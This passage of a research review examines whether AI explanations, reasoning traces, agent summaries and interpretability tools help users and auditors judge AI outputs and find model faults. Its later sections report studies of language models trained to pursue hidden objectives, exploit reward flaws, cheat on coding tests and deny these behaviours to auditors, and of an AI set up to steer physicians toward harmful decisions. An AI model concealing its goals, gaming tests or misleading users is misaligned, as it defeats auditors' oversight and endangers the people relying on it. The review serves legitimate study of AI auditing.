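In the first of three experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the image that completed a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and then after seeing a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

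Confidence, by contrast, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Explanations don't always raise confidence. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.78 or 5.70 with one, depending on the type of explanation.

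The second experiment gave similar puzzles to 100 new students in five groups. One group had no AI. The other four groups each saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave to each of the eight options. Each student attempted ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and the groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. There were no significant differences between the four groups with AI.

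Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes for which the student gave the right answer. It was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. Each figure comes from 20 students and 80 decisions, and the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), so the gap is not strong evidence against explanations.

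The two groups also differed in more than the format of what they saw. One group saw answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the other saw answers and probabilities from a network built for such puzzles. The two systems may have failed on different puzzles, and some puzzles are easier for people than others. The list of probabilities may also have helped students find a good alternative when the AI's first choice was wrong.

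The third experiment reversed the ranking. Eighty students answered ten law school admission questions like those in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. They had help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. One group saw explanations that Bansal and colleagues had prepared from a published study guide.

| Support | Followed correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
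| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. They did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, though they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. The evidence that they corrected more mistakes is less secure than the evidence on accuracy, because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying error.

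Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit written problems. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument itself, but has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. This fits the verification account. The prompts may also explain the difference, because ChatGPT was prompted to comment on every option for the logic questions but only on the best one for the puzzles. If students saw all the comments, they had reasons to consider the right answer even when ChatGPT had chosen a wrong one. The probabilities were also less informative for the logic questions, because ChatGPT was often very confident when it was wrong.

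According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper's first version was called "The Persuasion Paradox" and said that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. Since a revision in August 2026, the paper has instead concluded that no strategy was consistently best, which the results support much better than the original claim.

### Reading a model's reasoning

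Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested reasoning traces directly. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most participants could follow but not solve. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them correct, and judged whether each one was correct.

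| People saw the answer with | Accepted correct answers | Accepted incorrect answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the full trace accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more incorrect ones. The figures fit the conclusion better for one-sided arguments, which people also found the most helpful.

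Two-sided arguments helped people both accept more correct answers and reject more incorrect ones. Summaries did the same by smaller margins, although the paper says only two-sided arguments did both. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of several points could easily be due to chance. With two-sided arguments, acceptance of incorrect answers fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, which is promising, especially given Si and colleagues' similar result, but far from conclusive.

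Participants also rated how well they knew each problem, a rough measure of task expertise. When they said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged the answer correctly 47% of the time with no explanation and 57% to 59% with a trace, a summary or two-sided arguments. When they said they knew the answer, they did best with no explanation (80%). But few participants knew the answers, and some of these percentages seem to rest on only 13 judgements.

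Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help people judge the answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. People's accuracy did not improve, and those given persuasive explanations took longer to decide.

The layout of the reasoning may matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, and planted a mistake in one step of some solutions. People picked the faulty step 95.5% of the time when the reasoning was plain step-by-step, but only 57.1% of the time when it was a plan followed by its execution. They also wrongly saw a mistake in 7.7% of the sound solutions in the step-by-step format and 19.2%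 in the planned format. Yet slightly more people preferred the planned format than the step-by-step one.

The false-alarm rates correspond to about two and five mistakes in 26 judgements, so they are weak evidence of a difference. The gap in finding faulty steps is more convincing, but it too rests on only about 20 judgements per format. The task was easier than ordinary use in one way, because every planted mistake was in a visible step. In ordinary use, a model can also leave out a fact, and a reader who checks each step can still miss the omission.

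### Checking an agent's work

Language models now also carry out long tasks as agents, such as searching several websites to compare prices. The user returns to a result and a record of dozens of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check such records. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

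In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format was used for different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong result often said the process looked reasonable. A plan can look sensible even if one of its steps contains a mistake, and the flowchart shows the plan most clearly.

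For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. They compared it with the agent's existing display, which listed every action with screenshots.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the result correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

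Judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display. The new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct results, two of which people had rejected with the existing display. The new display also made people more confident when they missed a mistake. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent said it had met, even when the agent was wrong, and people may have taken the ticks for an independent check.

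The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. All the participants had some experience with agents, so the study can't show whether novices would have done worse. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which they said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which summarises interviews with 17 developers, similarly found that they spot-check agents' work and rarely review all of it.

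The full record of an agent's run often contains the evidence a reviewer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record had contradicted the error before the failure. The analysis had no human participants, but it suggests that a display could help by pointing out such contradictions instead of repeating the agent's own account of what it did.

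### Asking follow-up questions

Users can also test an answer by continuing the conversation. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT. Participants then tried the same questions again using suggested follow-ups, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Only three of 47 answers changed, all from wrong to right. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The follow-ups seem to have reassured people more often than they corrected answers, though the sample was small and most answers were already right.

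Talking with a language model also did little to help people with medical questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people tried to identify conditions and decide what to do in ten scenarios. According to the University of Oxford, those who used language models made no better decisions than those who used traditional methods such as online searches.

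Doctors are better placed to judge medical advice, but mistakes in it can still mislead them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had the training, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm.

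*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case, in which an AI gave advice chosen to mislead. In the study, 225 neurocritical care physicians from 42 countries made decisions about cases in their field. Each physician worked with both a helpful AI and one the researchers had set up to promote harmful choices. The experiment tested conversation as a whole, not an explanation method, so it can't show how much the AI's stated reasons contributed to the physicians' decisions.

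| | Helpful AI | Misleading AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly harder to mislead. These rates don't predict how often doctors would accept an ordinary AI's accidental mistakes. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the experiment said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

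## Do explanation tools help the people who build and audit AI models?

Engineers and auditors use explanations to judge a model as a whole, whereas doctors and fact-checkers use them to judge one answer at a time. An auditor might, for example, check whether a bleed detector relies on a scanner label printed in the corner of the image. Engineers and auditors succeed if they find real faults and don't report faults that aren't there.

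To measure whether explanation tools help, researchers plant faults in some models and leave others sound. The hit rate is the share of planted faults that people find. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound models in which they report a fault. Someone who reports the wrong fault in a faulty model has missed the planted fault and also sent colleagues looking for one that doesn't exist.

The table gives invented results for engineers who make 100 checks of faulty detectors and 100 checks of sound ones, with and without heatmaps.

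| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |

With heatmaps, the engineers' hit rate and false-alarm rate both rose by 20 points, and *d′* fell from 1.28 to 1.05. They became more willing to report a fault, but no better at telling faulty detectors from sound ones. Counting only hits would have made the heatmaps look helpful. If one detector in ten is faulty in practice, about 36% of the engineers' reports would be right without heatmaps and 21% with them. The extra hits might still be worth having if a missed fault would harm patients and a false alarm would waste only a day's work.

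These rates are hard to estimate precisely because an engineer who spends a day on one model makes only one decision, compared with 50 for a radiologist who reads 50 scans.

### Data scientists with standard tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and built those problems into an exercise. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company received 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used charts from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input.

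| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average, 38, for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

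For the four problems in the data itself, the hit rate was 25% (11 of 44). This rate overstates how well people did, because the questions pointed them to the relevant input and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a hit. Most people recognised that the model might be out of date, but one question asked directly whether it would work on current data.

Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the artificial jump in income at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Nobody did the exercise without a tool, so we don't know whether the tools helped a little, did nothing or made people less careful. The study didn't measure false alarms either.

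Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same models. About half saw explanations with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

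More expertise doesn't necessarily help people use explanation tools well. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on passenger records from the Titanic. Novices tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth, while experts often ignored it and wrote their own code. Some charts suggested that the model had overfitted to unusual data points. Several experts blamed SHAP for this, and only two recognised that the charts had exposed a possible problem in the data or model.

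Novices answered 81% of the questions about the model's outputs correctly and experts 74%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The experts were all 30 or younger and qualified mainly through an AI literacy test, so senior engineers might behave differently.

### Satisfied users of a no-code tool

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added SHAP and two other explanation methods to DashAI, a program that lets people train models without programming. They tested it with ten machine-learning novices and ten experts. Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each of the five explanation tasks, such as producing a SHAP chart for one prediction and interpreting it. The median rating for both usefulness and accuracy was 5 out of 5.

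Novices rated the explanations more highly than experts did, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts more often wanted further detail. Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that they could predict the system. But every participant saw explanations, so the study had no comparison group.

The study also did not plant a fault for participants to find. A novice who gave every explanation top marks and an expert who complained about missing detail might both have overlooked a model that relied on the wrong column of data. The data scientists in the census exercise were confident and still missed most of the problems in the data. To learn whether the explanations are useful, researchers would have to give people both faulty and sound models and see which ones they reject.

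### Looking for an unknown cue

Two earlier experiments did plant faults. They are mainly of historical interest because the image classifiers they used are now old, but they revealed a difficulty that also applies to newer tools.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. Most had some experience of machine learning. The testers saw photographs with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

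People judged a model that classified dog breeds in five conditions. In one, the model was sound. In another, it had learned to recognise breeds by their backgrounds, because every beagle in its training data stood in a canyon and every Great Pyrenees in snow. In the other three, the model had learned from random labels, had lost the weights in its last layer, or had to classify breeds it had never seen. People rejected the model in these three conditions mainly because it mislabelled the dogs, which an ordinary accuracy test would also have revealed.

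The background fault is a better test of the heatmaps because the test photographs had the same backgrounds and the labels would mostly have been right.

| Heatmap method | Average rating, sound model | Average rating, background fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people given heatmaps failed to identify faulty models. That conclusion seems too strong for the first two methods, since people rated the faulty model much lower than the sound one, and most said the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected. With Integrated Gradients, however, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. Some people may also have noticed the odd backgrounds in the photographs without help from the heatmaps, and the study had no group without heatmaps to check this.

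In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some faulty models relied on a visible cue, such as a tag or stripes added to the image, and others relied on a blurred background. The researchers compared people who were told which kinds of irrelevant cue the model might use with people who were not.

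Participants saw either labels alone or labels with one of three explanations: a SmoothGrad heatmap, the training images that most influenced the answer, or concept scores. A concept score estimates how strongly an answer depends on a chosen concept, such as floppy ears or a tag. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| People saw labels and | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
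|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were told what to look for and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty models. Heatmaps may have raised some doubts whether or not people were told, and concept scores may have done so among people who weren't told. These groups gave faulty models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only labels, and their median for sound models was no lower. But 3 is a neutral rating and doesn't show that anyone had found the fault.

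Heatmaps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to test images and measured how closely heatmaps matched its location, where 1 is a perfect match. On dog photographs, four heatmap methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that didn't. An engineer who saw a bright tag on such a heatmap would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. The methods separated the two kinds of model better on hand X-rays, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for those that didn't. However, they mostly failed to mark a blurred background even when the model relied on it.

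Despite these results, people can sometimes discover an unexpected cue. In Colin and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves, heatmaps helped people learn that a classifier used the background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some methods may reveal unknown cues, but it proposes a way to score the methods, and a high score wouldn't show that an engineer would notice the cue.

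### Hidden objectives in language models

A fault in a language model is often a recurring behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. Auditors can't rely on asking the model about the behaviour, because its answer may be a false denial.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

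This is good evidence that people can uncover a concealed objective, but it doesn't show how much interpretability tools, which reveal what happens inside a model, helped them do it. Marks and colleagues also used methods that need no view of the model's internals, such as having the model write the user's next message. To isolate the effect of interpretability tools, some teams would have to work without them but with the same data, time and other methods. Four teams are too few for that comparison, because one team's failure could be due to bad luck or less skill. All four also examined the same faulty model, so the experiment can't measure how often teams would report a concealed objective in a model that has none.

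Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor because it can start afresh each time, whereas human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained half on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations. They also trained every version not to confess, using a stronger method for half.

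The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times per condition, for a total of 896 audits per tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many text openings for the audited model to complete, and didn't look inside the audited model. Five interpretability tools had mixed effects that depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

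| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average effect of interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Some clear successes don't show up in the averages. For one version of the model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often name. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only varied the prompts.

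Sometimes a tool provided the right clue but the agent didn't use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The agent's success rate measures how often it finds the planted behaviour, and it is lenient because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Every model had a planted behaviour, so we don't know how often the agent would have reported a fault in a sound model. False alarms could be a problem. When one tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. False alarms are also hard to identify, because the original Llama model may have had faults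 that nobody planted.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for interpretability tools to find. If researchers train a model to keep one word secret, that word may stand out in the model's internal activity during an unrelated conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is often visible in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which part of the prompt matters.

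*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on such ordinary behaviours. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

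The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some edits had made a large difference and others little or none, so an agent that always said "yes" would do badly. This test therefore penalises false alarms, unlike the one with planted behaviours.

The agent did no better with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes internal activity in words than by reading the conversation alone. This held for two audited models and for agents from three AI companies. Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles, and the researchers tried hard to get better results from all three tools, so the result is probably not due to lack of effort.

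The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Output from the tool that writes descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current tools bring no clear gains to AI auditors, but it cites this work for that conclusion, so it is not independent evidence.

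The test is still a proxy task, closely related to forward simulation. An auditor who wants to know whether changing the prompt matters can change it and see. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if a tool fails when researchers can check the answer, they should trust it less when they can't, such as when a model may have behaved well only because it recognised a test.

The agent also received a hypothesis, whereas an auditor may need a tool to suggest one. The researchers looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the hypothesis. They found that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour, so the tool may not have been necessary.

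### From AI auditors to human ones

If an AI agent finds more faults when it has a tool, the tool's output must contain something useful or prompt a better search. A person might still overlook the useful information, as the data scientists missed the jump at age 38. If the tool doesn't help the agent find more faults, it might still help a person. The agent never used a simple text-completion tool in two-thirds of the audits where it was available, and training might prevent a human auditor from making the same mistake. People might also recognise a pattern in a chart when an agent receives the same information only as a list of features.

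An AI agent can also be the intended user of explanation tools rather than a stand-in for a person, since companies can use agents to audit new models before release. Testing the tools with those agents can show which ones to give them, even if it can't show what a human auditor would do with the same tools.

A similar test with people would take a lot of labor. Suppose 40 auditors each examine two faulty models and two sound ones, and half of the auditors have an interpretability tool. If each audit takes a day, the study needs 160 working days, but each group performs only 40 audits of faulty models. If both groups detect the fault in about half of those audits, the difference between their detection rates would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, even if every audit were independent.
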